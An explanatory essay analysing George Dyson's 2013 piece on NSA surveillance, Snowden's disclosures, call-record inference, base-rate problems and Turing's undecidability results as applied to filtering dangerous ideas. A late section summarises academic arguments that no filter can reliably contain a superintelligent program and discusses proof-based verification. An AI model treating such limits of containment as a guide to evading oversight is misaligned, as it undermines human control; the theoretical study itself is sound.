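# George Dyson's 2013 essay "NSA: The Decision Problem"

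## What the essay is and how it came to be written

George Dyson's *NSA: The Decision Problem* (2013) is a short essay about mass surveillance and the limits of computation. Dyson, an American historian of technology, published it in July 2013, seven weeks after the first newspaper reports based on documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). He argues that the ultimate goal of signals intelligence, the interception of communications and other electronic signals, is to learn what people think, and that machines can now guess this well enough for the purpose. He also argues that no such system can reliably tell dangerous ideas from good ones that merely look suspicious. He bases this claim on a result that the mathematician Alan Turing published in 1936. In Dyson's view, a state that tried to filter out dangerous ideas would also suppress original ones.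 He wants data collection to continue, but in the open, under public rules and a public court.

### An essay for a German newspaper

Frank Schirrmacher, co-publisher of the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ), a leading German national newspaper, commissioned the essay. The FAZ printed it on 26 July 2013, and the website Edge dates its own version 27 July.

Edge publishes essays and conversations, mostly by scientists and people who write about science. According to press notices collected in Edge (2013), it is an online salon, and the New York literary agent John Brockman set up the foundation behind it in 1996. Brockman calls his circle the "third culture", by which he means scientists who address the general public directly on basic questions of human existence. Some pieces on Edge come with a discussion called the Reality Club, in which other contributors publish signed replies. The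 discussion of *The Age of the Informavore*, Edge's 2009 interview with Schirrmacher, drew more than a dozen commenters, including the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker. Dyson's essay drew one, the technology writer Nicholas Carr, who wrote *Carr Responds to Dyson* (2013), and Dyson added a short postscript.

Schirrmacher's dealings with Edge went back thirteen years. In May 2000, according to the tributes in Edge's *Frank Schirrmacher 1959-2014* (2014), he published a manifesto urging Europe to take up the third culture, then opened the Feuilleton, the culture and science pages he edited, to scientists and programmers. That June he filled six of its pages with letters of the human genome. The FAZ and Edge often ran the same piece at the same time, and Dyson was one of a handful of technology writers to whom Schirrmacher gave regular space. Dyson recalled that whenever he sent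 in a commissioned piece, Schirrmacher replied quickly, often within minutes, and that the reply was as interesting as the piece Dyson had laboured over for days. In one such reply, in 2009, Schirrmacher asked whether the financial crisis had been the first event in which the machines had taken over.

The two had also discussed state surveillance well before Snowden. In October 2011 Schirrmacher gave an entire Sunday Feuilleton to the *Staatstrojaner*, spyware that the German government had been placing on people's computers, and printed page after page of its code, which hackers from the Chaos Computer Club had reverse-engineered. In *Code Is Law*, Schirrmacher (2011) was troubled that the program took a screenshot every second. He wrote that pictures of someone drafting a text shadow the thought process itself. In a reaction that Brockman published alongside the article, Dyson thought that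 surveillance was moving from reading people's thoughts towards "writing our thoughts as well", since people did more and more of their thinking on their devices. The premise of the NSA essay, that the real object of surveillance is thought, therefore predates the disclosures that gave Dyson the occasion to publish the essay.

By the summer of 2013 Schirrmacher had published a related book, *Ego: The Game of Life*, which argued that capitalism after the fall of communism had grown into an unlimited market for information, in which companies and intelligence agencies build a digital double of each person. On 2 July he told Görtz (2013), in *Digital disobedience*, an interview for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, that transparency had to come first. He said citizens should be able to demand a yearly account of what others had gathered, stored and read about them, and that secret services needed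 democratic control. Dyson's call for openness three and a half weeks later agreed with his editor's. But Schirrmacher also wanted people to refuse to go along and Europeans to build their own search engines, whereas Dyson was ready to accept very large collections of data so long as the public knew the rules.

### What Snowden had disclosed

Snowden was an NSA contractor. On 5 June 2013 the British newspaper *The Guardian* published the first article based on his documents. Within days the press had described two separate programmes, and the US government then confirmed both. The fullest official accounts come from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent bipartisan agency within the executive branch. Thirteen senators asked the board to investigate, and it published a report on each programme in 2014, too late for Dyson to use.

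The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) describes one programme, in which the NSA collected records of most Americans' telephone calls, including purely domestic ones, under an order that a special court renewed about every ninety days. Such records are metadata, which is data about a communication, such as who contacted whom and when, as opposed to its content. The NSA did not collect the conversations themselves under this programme, but it collected the metadata in bulk, so records of a person's calls went into the database whether or not anyone suspected that person of anything.

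Under PRISM, the US government obtained communications from US internet companies. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014), each target had to be a foreigner whom the government reasonably believed to be outside the United States. The government sent the target's "selector", such as an email address, to the company that provided the service. The law then compelled the company to hand over the communications sent to or from that address, including their content. The Board later added on the legal site Just Security that the FBI sends the selectors on the NSA's behalf, and that when the NSA drops a selector, the government asks the company to stop providing the communications.

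Under PRISM, the government did not have to show probable cause against a target or tell the court which individuals it was targeting. It also collected messages that Americans wrote to a target, and the Board was uneasy about how many there might be.

Dyson treats the two programmes as one. He names only PRISM, and in the paragraph that introduces it he writes of "wholesale, indiscriminate data collection", which describes the telephone programme much better than it describes PRISM. He also disputes the NSA's defence that it captured only metadata. That defence could hold for the telephone records, but under PRISM the agency received the text of emails. The mistake was easy to make in July 2013, and the Board remarked that early reports had used the name PRISM inaccurately. The mistake affects how one reads the essay because Dyson's account of machines that reconstruct thoughts from links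 depends on somebody holding the links of a great many people, and the telephone programme came much closer to that than PRISM did.

The Board judged the surveillance of foreign targets valuable and effective, but concluded, in a passage quoted by FreeGovInfo, that the government should end the telephone programme. Congress replaced the telephone programme with a successor, which led to one significant investigation between 2015 and 2019, according to Setzer (2020) in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*. The NSA suspended the successor in early 2019 over compliance problems.

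### The Corona satellites

Dyson opens the essay with Corona, a secret US programme of photographic spy satellites. Its first success came on 19 August 1960, when an American transport aircraft, on its third pass, caught a metal capsule parachuting down from orbit over the Pacific near Hawaii. The capsule was about the size of a large kitchen sink and held 3,000 feet of film from seven orbits, covering 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory that was closed to overflights. Dyson counts 13 failed attempts before this success and 126 missions over the 12 years after it. President Clinton ordered the programme declassified in 1995, and Albert Wheelon, a former CIA official, then compared its effect to that of a floodlight in a darkened warehouse.

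Corona is an odd place to start an essay against secrecy, as Dyson knows. He concedes that secrecy was essential to the programme, since any reasonable politician who had to face the taxpayers would have cancelled it after the eleventh or twelfth failure. He is more interested in how the story ended, when the programme was made public and nobody had to regret it. In a postscript of 2 August, *Three Additional Points* (2013), he explained that the pictures had mattered so much because they showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer missiles and launchers than Americans had feared, which slowed the arms race.

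Dyson calls Corona a joint venture of the CIA, the NSA and the Department of Defense. It is better known as a programme of the CIA and the Air Force, and the NSA's work is signals intelligence, not satellite photography. Including the NSA makes the parallel with PRISM look closer than it may have been. Dyson also calls Google Earth "Corona's direct descendant", because the firms and experts who worked on Corona around Sunnyvale, California, helped to produce Silicon Valley, and because satellite images that were once secret are now free to anyone. This shows that the two came from the same area and had similar products, but he traces no line of engineering or ownership from one to the other.

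### The essay among Dyson's other writings

Dyson was born in 1953, the son of the physicist Freeman Dyson and the mathematician Verena Huber-Dyson. Before he wrote about the history of computing, he dropped out of high school, lived in a treehouse for three years and spent two decades in British Columbia designing kayaks and researching their history. His first book on computing, *Darwin among the Machines* (1997), traces the idea of artificial minds from Thomas Hobbes to the mathematician John von Neumann and treats the global network as something that evolves.

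In October 2005, Google engineers invited Dyson to visit. In *Turing's Cathedral* (2005), an essay that shares its title with his later book, he reports that one of his hosts said the company was scanning books for an AI to read, not for people. This earlier essay already contains much of what he would write about the NSA. A conventional computer finds an item by its address, so every instruction has to specify an exact location in memory. A search engine finds the item by its content, and Dyson described the layer that makes this possible as a map, built by counting what connects to what, and how often. Following von Neumann, he thought the nervous system relies on similar statistics.

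The same 2005 essay divides problems into three kinds. Computers can solve the first kind. The second kind, which Turing's 1936 work brought to light, can be stated exactly, but no mechanical procedure gives a definite result. The third kind consists of questions that people cannot put into unambiguous language at all, such as what makes a drawing look like a cat. Dyson believed that people do most of their living and thinking among questions of this third kind. "Is this idea dangerous?" seems to belong there rather than among Turing's exactly stated problems. By Dyson's own scheme, then, the step from programs to ideas needs more argument than he gave it in 2013.

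*Turing's Cathedral* (Dyson, 2012) is a history of the computer that von Neumann's group built at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The book had been ten years in the making, as Altena remarked in *The Dark Digital Universe*, a 2012 interview with Dyson. The NSA essay depends on a point Dyson makes in the book, that Turing proved there is no systematic way to tell what a code will do by looking at it. In the book he welcomes this unpredictability because it makes the digital universe interesting. A year later he applied the idea to the policing of ideas, where the same unpredictability means that no one can have a guarantee.

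Dyson's views later changed. In *AI That Evolves in the Wild* (2019), a talk to scientists and scholars, he complained that readers stop at Turing's 1936 paper and never reach the 1939 one, which he had quoted in the NSA essay. He mainly argued that the most interesting computation on the internet had become analog, in the sense that meaning lies in continuous quantities such as relative frequencies and no longer in exact strings of code. He said that such systems have no program in which someone could change a bit and get a different outcome, and that people fool themselves when they think a program is in control somewhere.

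The computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis, who was in the audience, objected that analog and digital designs are two engineering solutions to the problem of noise, with no fundamental difference between them. Seth Lloyd, a physicist also in the audience, thought that Claude Shannon had settled the question in the 1940s by showing that a continuous signal with noise and limited power and bandwidth is in effect digital. Dyson cheerfully admitted overstating the distinction, but he still held that nature builds very intelligent systems without any algorithm.

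Dyson took up the theme again in *Analogia* (2020), a book about technology beyond programmable control, and appears to have made no extended public statement about the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. His later position is slightly at odds with the NSA essay, which in 2013 derived the limit of machine control from a theorem about programs. By 2019 he was most interested in systems that, by his own description, have no program, so the theorem would not apply to them.

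## How data about searches and contacts could reveal what people think

In the NSA essay, Dyson describes how an agency could use records to work out what people think, starting with search engines. When people type queries and choose among the results, the engine records links between each person and particular words, images and ideas. Dyson thinks these links do more than reflect people's thoughts, because the words and images increasingly "constitute" them. Anyone who captures enough links over a long enough time can establish meaning, follow an idea from one search to the next and reconstruct what the person has been thinking. Dyson says it is then "only a short step" to suggesting what the person may think next.

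The last stage is acting on these guesses. Dyson writes that the United States already connects suspects to dangerous ideas and authorises a drone strike if the links and suspicions are strong enough. He expects that it will soon become "technically irresistible" to exterminate the ideas instead of killing the people who may hold them. He does not say how anyone would do that, and he offers no evidence that the step from guessing present thoughts to guessing future ones is short. His main objection to the last stage rests on Turing's 1936 proof and would hold no matter how accurate the guesses became.

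Dyson argues that a machine does not have to know what anyone thinks, since one person never really knows what another thinks either: "A reasonable guess at what you are thinking is good enough." This fits his long-held view of machine intelligence. In his half of *The Pancake People, or, The Gods Are Pounding My Head* (2005), an exchange with the playwright Richard Foreman, Dyson quoted Turing's 1947 remark that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent. He added that in 1949 Turing gave a computer in Manchester a random number generator, driven by electronic noise, so it could occasionally take a wild guess.

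But whether a guess is good enough depends on how it is used. A search engine that misjudges a user shows them a useless advertisement, while an intelligence agency that makes the same mistake may watch an innocent person for years or, at the end of Dyson's sequence, kill them.

### What records of contacts show

The middle step, from links to meaning, has good support, even for telephone records that contain no conversation. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's 2014 report on the phone-records programme repeats examples from a privacy group. In one, someone calls an HIV testing service, then a doctor, then a health insurer, all within an hour. In another, someone gets a call from the local office of the National Rifle Association during a campaign against gun legislation and immediately calls their representatives in Congress. Anyone could guess what these calls were about without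 a recording, and the second example also suggests the person's opinion. All four technologists who testified at the Board's workshop in July 2013 agreed that such records, in bulk, can reveal at least as much as the conversations.

Analysts learn more from the records by contact chaining. They start with a "seed", a number they suspect, and retrieve every number in contact with it (the first hop), then every number in contact with those (the second hop), and then a third hop. The Board gave a hypothetical case in which a suspect, A, often calls D, E and F. The records of those three numbers show that E and F also call each other, always around the time one of them has spoken to A, while D has no evident tie to A's other contacts. Investigators would look at E and F first. A's records alone would not have shown the calls between E and F.

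The Stanford mathematician Keith Devlin described stronger methods than this in *Mathematicians Discuss the Snowden Revelations* (2014), a discussion that Michael Harris and Allyn Jackson introduced in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. From 2002 to 2006 he worked on an unclassified Defense Department project about finding intelligence in massive data, and he watched systems build deeply personal profiles from scattered public facts within seconds. When officials said "It's just metadata", he suspected a deliberate attempt to mislead.

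These examples mostly concern relationships, habits, illness and politics. Intentions are harder to infer, as one of the Board's cases shows. On 8 September 2009 Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, searched online for home improvement stores in Queens, New York, apparently to buy acid for explosives. Dyson has in mind searches like this, which reveal a plan, but many people search for hardware stores. The FBI could make sense of Zazi's search because the NSA had just intercepted emails in which he asked an Al Qaeda courier in Pakistan how to mix explosives, and agents were already monitoring his internet activity.

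### Turing on intuition, ingenuity and the oracle

Dyson calls data mining by Google and the NSA "the realization of what Alan Turing was getting at" in 1939, referring to Turing's doctoral thesis, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938, published 1939). The thesis starts from Kurt Gödel's theorem that every system of logic is in a certain sense incomplete. Gödel's proof also indicates how to build a more complete system from an existing one. Turing asked how far a mathematician could get by repeating that step, and he labeled the stages with ordinals, numbers that continue the count past all the finite ones.

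In section 11 Turing explains the purpose of this. He treats mathematical reasoning as a combination of intuition and ingenuity. Intuition means making spontaneous judgements without conscious reasoning, such as that every positive whole number breaks down into primes in only one way. These judgements are often but not always right. Ingenuity means arranging propositions, and perhaps drawings, so that nobody can seriously doubt the intuitive steps that remain. A formal logic reduces the need for intuition by fixing in advance which inferences are valid, and ingenuity is then used to choose the most useful ones. In principle, Turing writes, even "ingenuity is replaced by patience", because one can list everything the rules prove and search the list for the wanted theorem.

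Dyson's quotation, "how far it is possible to eliminate intuition, and leave only ingenuity", comes from this discussion. Turing answers in the next paragraph that no formal logic can wholly eliminate intuition. He therefore turns to logics in which some steps are not mechanical. A person recognises by intuition that a certain formula represents an ordinal, and the remaining steps follow fixed rules. Turing wanted the steps that relied on intuition to be easy to identify and to strain it as little as possible. Dyson quotes the question without the answer, which makes Turing's passage sound more hopeful about mechanising intuition than it is.

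Turing introduces the oracle in section 4, for a different purpose. He imagines "some unspecified means" of solving what he calls number-theoretic problems, roughly, questions of whether a given computable function equals zero infinitely often. He says only "that it cannot be a machine". A machine with access to the oracle, called an o-machine, follows an ordinary table of instructions until it reaches one special state. It then refers a formula to the oracle and enters one of two further states, depending on the answer. Turing used the o-machine as a theoretical device, not a proposal for something to build, to show that some problems remain unsolvable even with an oracle. No o-machine can determine, for every o-machine, whether it will go on printing figures forever.

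Google's computers are machines and an oracle, by definition, is not, so data mining does not literally realise Turing's idea. Dyson also writes as though Turing had asked his question about intuition "in postulating" the oracle machine, but Turing does not mention the oracle when he discusses intuition.

Dyson's book *Turing's Cathedral* supports a more charitable reading. It describes a search engine as a deterministic machine except where people choose which results are meaningful and click on them. Each click adds slightly to the machine's store of knowledge. "This is what Turing defined as an oracle machine," Dyson writes. On this reading, the users are the oracle, which meets Turing's condition that the oracle is not a machine. Elsewhere in the book, Dyson suggests that intelligence may work the same way, with intuition bridging the gaps between runs of logical steps.

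The analogy between a search engine's users and Turing's oracle works well enough, though the oracle always answers an exact question correctly, while a user merely prefers one page to another. The analogy works less well for surveillance. A search engine can learn from clicks which pages people find useful, but not which people are dangerous. An agency would need many confirmed cases to learn that, and it has few.

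Dyson also claims that Turing "was already explicit that it is the metadata that count", but the essay quotes no passage to support this. The discussion of intuition and the account of the oracle in Turing's thesis contain nothing like it. The nearest word in the thesis's opening section is "metads", a device of the logician Alonzo Church that Turing briefly mentions as an alternative to Gödel's method of turning formulas into numbers. The resemblance is only verbal, since a Gödel number encodes every symbol of a formula, whereas a telephone record leaves out the conversation.

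The idea much more likely comes from von Neumann, whose statistical view of the nervous system Dyson had applied to search engines in 2005. In the exchange with Foreman, Dyson said of Google, "What connects where, and how frequently, is more important than the underlying code". This is nearly the same as the claim he made about metadata eight years later, and it doesn't involve Turing. Misattributing the idea to Turing does little harm to the argument, since the evidence from call records doesn't depend on his authority.

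### When machines do the reading

According to Dyson, the NSA defended its mass collection by saying that machines, not people, view the data, so legally nobody is reading it. He cites no official or document for this. "This alone should be cause for alarm," he writes. He doesn't explain why, but the reason follows from his account of how the system works. If a machine can make a reasonable guess at someone's thoughts, it does what people fear from a human reader, and it can do so for far more people than human readers could cover. Dyson had already encountered the idea of machine readers when he visited Google.

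The phone-records programme shows what the defence could mean in practice. The NSA kept the records for five years, but analysts could see them only by querying a particular number, and only after one of 22 designated officials had found reasonable suspicion that the number was connected with terrorism. Most records presumably sat unread. The Board called these rules valuable and found no deliberate abuse, but it still thought that collection itself did damage. A journalist's source or a member of a controversial group who knows that the government stores a record of every call may decide not to call, whether or not anyone reads the record. The Board expected this effect but did not measure it. If the Board is right, who reads the data matters less than the NSA or Dyson supposed.

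Congress is still debating a similar question. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that Section 702, the law behind PRISM, lapsed on 12 June 2026, and that collection continues under a one-year certification the surveillance court approved in March. The government wants the law restored. Critics want to require officials to get a warrant before searching the collected messages for Americans' communications, which would treat the search as an intrusion separate from the collection. In *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Guariglia (2026) expected collection to stop within a few months unless Congress acted.

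Dyson thinks the debate over national security and the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, is too narrow. For him the "fundamental decision" is whether human or machine intelligence gets the upper hand. He says Turing anticipated this decision, but again cites no source. In *Turing's Cathedral* he quotes a 1948 report in which Turing observed that people are unwilling to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power, and that this is as true of intellectuals as of anyone, since "they have more to lose". In that remark Turing discusses rivalry but doesn't say who should be in charge.

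The choice was less stark in the programmes of 2013. In the phone-records programme, officials approved the seed numbers, analysts studied the results and the FBI decided what to investigate. Devlin made the same point from experience: "Data mining systems don't identify and take out terrorist groups; people do." His team studied how to help human analysts, because an analyst with a suspicion has to persuade a chain of command, and each person in it needs to know where the information came from and how reliable it is. Software had real power earlier in the process, since it determined which few of an enormous number of records anyone would look at, but that did not amount to having the upper hand. Dyson's own picture of the search engine blurs the contrast further, since the engine gets much of its intelligence from human clicks.

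### Why rare targets are hard to find

Dyson does not discuss a more ordinary problem that arises before any question of machine supremacy, which is that when plotters are rare, even an accurate test flags mostly innocent people. Suppose that 3,000 people in a population of 300 million are plotting attacks. The base rate, or the share of a population that has the property a test looks for, is one in 100,000. Suppose also that a test catches 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else, which is much more accurate than one could reasonably expect. The test flags 2,970 plotters. It also produces 2,999,970 false positives, which are harmless people marked as dangerous. About one flagged person in 1,011 is a plotter.

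Catching the last 30 plotters would hardly change this. For half of the people flagged to be plotters, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 101,000. The alternative is to test a group in which plotters are more common, as the last row of the table shows with invented figures.

| Group | Plotters in it | False-positive rate | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged |
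|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million residents | 3,000 | 1% | 2,970 | 2,999,970 |
| 300 million residents | 3,000 | 0.1% | 2,970 | 299,997 |
| 300 million residents | 3,000 | about 1 in 101,000 | 2,970 | about 2,970 |
| 10,000 contacts of suspects | 100 | 1% | 99 | 99 |

The last row is close to what a defender of the NSA would say. Agencies mostly do not screen everybody. They follow contacts outward from people they already suspect, and a test that is useless for screening a whole country may still help among those contacts. On this account, the NSA wanted everyone's phone records because it could not know in advance whose it would need. The Board listed the advantages as speed, a view of contacts several hops out, and five years of history, whereas telephone companies had to keep records for only 18 months.

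The reply is good for the first hop but gets weaker with each further hop. If every number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, a single seed number would lead to 100 numbers at the first hop, 10,000 at the second and a million at the third. Plotters may be nearly as rare in a group that large as in the general population.

Devlin reached a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. He wrote that his project never found a way to turn wide collections of data into something an analyst could act on, and that what the researchers learned convinced him the goal was impossible. He was not surprised that the Boston Marathon bombers of 2013 had been on watch lists, since he assumed the searches were turning up hundreds or perhaps thousands of people with similar profiles. He thought the same tools could be of real benefit if agencies used them in a "narrow and deep" way, on the few people whom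 human sources had already identified. Devlin had no security clearance and was giving an opinion. His claim that collecting more data always makes the search harder is too strong, because data on more people adds noise, but knowing more about each person can make a guess more accurate.

### Whether the programmes worked

After Snowden's disclosures, the intelligence agencies listed 54 counterterrorism successes to which the two programmes had contributed. Twelve involved the phone records, and the Board examined each of these using classified material. It did not find "a single instance involving a threat to the United States" in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In five cases, the records helped to show that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts. In most of the others, the records duplicated what the FBI had found on its own.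 In the Zazi case, they supplied a telephone number for an accomplice the FBI already knew about.

The strongest example in the programme's favour was the case of Basaaly Moalin. In 2007 the NSA was tracking a phone number in Somalia because of the militant group Al Shabaab, and found an indirect connection to a number in San Diego. The FBI traced the second number to Moalin, whom it had investigated some years before. In 2013 he and three others were convicted of sending money to the group. None of them had planned an attack. The Board thought that the FBI might have found Moalin anyway, because his number had already come up in other investigations.

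Officials also argued that the programme could have exposed Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the hijackers of 11 September 2001, who telephoned an Al Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego in early 2000. The NSA listened to the calls but did not know where they came from. The Board replied that the NSA knew the Yemeni number, so the government could have asked American telephone companies for records of calls to that number alone. Some officials defended the programme as insurance, worth having even if it had not yet helped. The Board was unpersuaded, since the programme had given no warning of the subway plot or of two other attempted bombings. It accepted that intelligence is cumulative and that a useful tool need not produce the decisive clue, but it wanted stronger evidence from a programme that affected nearly every American. ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal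 and ineffective* reports that three of the five members agreed with the conclusions and two did not.

The Board viewed Section 702 very differently. According to The Washington Times (2014), the programme had supported about 20 existing investigations that the Board reviewed, and had also led the government to people it had not known were involved in terrorism. The Board also credited it with a key role in discovering and disrupting specific plots. The share of terrorism reporting that drew on Section 702 had risen every year since Congress passed the law.

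This is some evidence for Devlin's advice to search narrowly and deeply, but the comparison is imperfect because only Section 702 also gave analysts the content of messages. Neither programme tried to work out from a person's searches and contacts what that person thinks and will think next, which is what Dyson describes. Even for the narrower question of whether surveillance stops attacks, the Board found the government's methods inadequate, and in 2014 it recommended that the government develop a comprehensive way to measure how well its counterterrorism programmes work.

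## Turing's proof and the claim that dangerous ideas cannot be filtered out

Better data might reduce the errors that Devlin and the Board described, but it would not answer Dyson's main objection. He writes that it "will never be entirely possible" to separate truly dangerous ideas from good ones that look suspicious "without trying them out". Turing's theorem is about computer programs, and most of what Dyson says holds for programs, but he gives almost no argument for extending the theorem to ideas.

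### Hilbert's question and Turing's answer

The mathematician David Hilbert, at Göttingen, asked whether a mechanical procedure could determine, for any formula of logic, whether the formula is provable. This is the decision problem, or *Entscheidungsproblem*. If such a procedure existed, a clerk could in principle find out whether a conjecture is provable by following a rule book. A yes-or-no question is undecidable when no single procedure gives the right answer in every case.

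Proving that no procedure exists requires defining what a procedure is. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, started from a person computing with a pencil on squared paper. His imaginary machine has a finite number of internal states and scans a tape divided into squares, one square at a time. The current state and the scanned symbol determine whether the machine writes or erases a symbol, moves one square along the tape, or changes state. A finite table lists these rules. Turing showed how to rewrite any such table as a single whole number, so one machine can take the description of another as its input.

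He then asked whether some machine could determine, from the description of any other, whether the other would go on printing 0s and 1s forever. If such a tester existed, Turing could use it to build a machine, H, that checks the whole numbers in order and picks out those that describe machines which print forever. H prints the first digit of the first machine it picks, the second digit of the second, and so on. Eventually H reaches its own number. The tester must find that H prints forever, because H finishes every stage of its work and so never stops printing. But to compute its next digit, H must now follow instructions that end with computing that same digit, so it gets stuck. This is a contradiction, so no such tester exists.

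Turing next considers a simpler question, whether a given machine ever prints 0. Suppose some machine could always answer it. For any machine M, Turing imagines a series of variants. The first replaces M's first 0 with another mark, the second replaces the first two 0s, and so on. If M prints infinitely many 0s, every variant still prints a 0 somewhere. If M prints only finitely many, some variant prints none. So Turing builds a machine, G, that checks M and its variants in turn and prints a 0 whenever it finds one that never prints 0. Finding out whether G ever prints 0 would then show whether M prints infinitely many. The same method works for 1s, and the two answers together would show whether M prints forever. No machine can determine that, so no machine can always tell whether another ever prints 0.

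Finally Turing connects machines to logic. For each machine M he writes a formula, containing M's table in logical notation, which means that a 0 appears on M's tape at some stage. If M prints a 0, the formula is provable, because one can derive the state of the tape at each stage from the stage before until the 0 appears. Conversely, if the formula is provable, M prints a 0, because the logic proves only true statements. A procedure for deciding whether a formula is provable would therefore decide whether any machine ever prints 0. No procedure can do that, so Hilbert's problem has no solution. Alonzo Church had already reached the same conclusion by a different method, and Turing later corrected some formal errors in his own proof without changing the result.

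Dyson states Hilbert's question accurately, but in applying the answer he makes a slip that does little to weaken his argument. He limits the answer to systems "complicated enough to include even simple arithmetic", a condition familiar from Gödel's theorem. Turing called his own result "quite different" from Gödel's. Gödel had found statements that a particular system can neither prove nor disprove, whereas Turing showed that no general method can determine which formulas are provable, even in a logic with no numbers built in.

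### A perfect filter for programs is impossible

Computer scientists usually restate Turing's result as the halting problem. No procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run forever. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a librarian whose catalogue states whether each book will have a sequel. One author looks up their own book and does the opposite of what the catalogue states, so the catalogue is wrong either way. Rice's theorem extends the result to yes-or-no questions about what a program computes. No procedure can answer such a question correctly for all programs, unless the answer is the same for every program.

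No filter can always tell whether a program is dangerous. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses a short construction to argue this about AI. For any program P, one can write a new program that runs P in a simulation, where P can do no damage, and then, if P finishes, does something forbidden, such as wiping a hospital's records. The new program is dangerous exactly when P halts, so a filter that always gave the right verdict would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

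Suppose P looks for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. The combined program is safe if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is true, and dangerous if it is false. Anyone who wants to judge the program correctly has to settle the conjecture.

Every filter that always answers therefore admits something dangerous or blocks something safe. It must also make infinitely many mistakes, because someone could correct a finite number with a list of exceptions, and the corrected filter would be perfect. But the proof doesn't show what share of the programs people actually write would be misjudged, which could be half of them or one in a trillion.

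Turing's proof is about machines with an endless tape, so one could object that it doesn't cover real computers, which have limited memory. With limited memory, a program can be in only a finite number of states, and in principle one could check them all. Melo and colleagues reply that the number of states doubles with each bit of memory, so even a megabit would give about 2^1,000,000 states. Checking a computer this way would take a much larger computer, and checking that one would take a larger one still.

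### Where Dyson overstates the result

Dyson writes that there is no systematic way to know in advance what every piece of code will do "except to let the codes run, and find out". The first half is correct because it is about every piece of code; the behavior of some programs can be known in advance. But running a program reveals harm only if the harm occurs. A program that has run for a year without wiping any records might still wipe them later.

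Running a Turing machine for longer cannot prove that it never halts. One example comes from a contest to find the machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before it halts. Alfonseca and colleagues reported that the best known machine with five states runs for 47,176,870 steps, and that about 40 others of that size were thought never to halt, though nobody had proved it. An online collaboration settled the question with a proof in 2024.

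Dyson's claim that "no firewall that admits anything new can ever keep everything dangerous out" is too strong. A filter could admit a program only if it comes with a proof that it will never perform the forbidden act. Finding a proof may be hard, but checking one is mechanical. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that the checker is a small piece of code that people have verified, so the AI that wrote the proof need not be reliable. An unlimited number of new programs could pass this filter, and none would be dangerous in the sense the filter defines.

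But some safe programs can never get through the filter. Suppose every safe program had a proof of its safety. Then one could run any program while searching through all possible proofs. Eventually either the program would do harm or a proof would turn up. This would be a general procedure for deciding whether a program is safe, which cannot exist. So some safe programs have no proof under the filter's rules.

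Dyson's better claim is that a system with "absolute power to protect itself against dangerous ideas" will also be "defensive against original and creative thoughts". This is close to what is true of programs, where total protection also excludes some harmless ones. But the excluded programs need not be original, since a dull program may lack a proof that it is harmless and an ingenious one may have a short proof. Dyson needs a further assumption, that unfamiliar work is harder to certify. This is plausible, because people develop methods for the kinds of work they already know, but it isn't part of Turing's result.

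Proving software safe used to take experts years, but it also takes much less work now than it did in 2013. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its AI model Claude has proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs built from those libraries. They guarantee that each program exits normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. There are roughly 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, too many for anyone to test, so in this case people know in advance what code will do without running it.

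The guarantee assumes a simplified model of one kind of processor and operating system, and the libraries may have other bugs. Claude also failed to prove some of its targets, and a filter that required proofs would have rejected those even if they were safe. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes a similar finding from a test of software written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. In 105 million runs, the tester found no memory errors in the application code but found two bugs, both in places the proofs did not cover.

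### From programs to ideas

The filter argument works only if someone has defined the forbidden act. Wayne (2026) writes of a tool for checking software designs, in *What TLA+ can and can't check*: "To verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". "Never writes outside its own memory" is such a property, but "dangerous" is not when applied to an idea, and Dyson does not define it. A government and its opponents would list very different ideas as dangerous. Until someone defines the term, a filter's verdicts are neither right nor wrong, so no theorem can apply to them.

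Ideas also have no fixed formal language. A program's text and input determine what it will do, whereas the same sentence may be a threat in a letter and a joke between friends. Turing could translate any machine into a formula because machines and formulas both consist of symbols that follow exact rules, and no one has a comparable translation for thoughts. In 2005, Dyson himself distinguished between Turing's questions and questions that resist exact wording.

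Even with an agreed language and definition, whether an idea is dangerous would also depend on the person and the circumstances. Instructions for making explosives are useful in a quarry. Zazi's search for home improvement stores was alarming only because of who he was and what he had written to Pakistan. The filter could also take the person and the circumstances as inputs, much as Alfonseca and colleagues include the state of the world among a program's inputs. But no agency has all that information, and the filter would fail for lack of it long before undecidability became a problem.

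The theorem does apply to one odd kind of idea, a written plan to run a certain program and set off a bomb if the program ever halts. If the planner is sure to follow it, the plan ends in an explosion exactly when the program halts, so no procedure can correctly determine for every such plan whether it ends in an explosion. But a censor could ban all plans of this form, including those that would never lead to an explosion, and the public would lose nothing of value. Applied strictly, then, Turing's result does not lead to the loss that Dyson fears.

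Dyson borrows the remedy of trying things out from computing, where it settles only some cases. It is also less conclusive for ideas than for programs. An ordinary program gives the same result each time it runs on the same input, but people who try out an idea change the world in the process, and a constitution that works in one country may fail in another.

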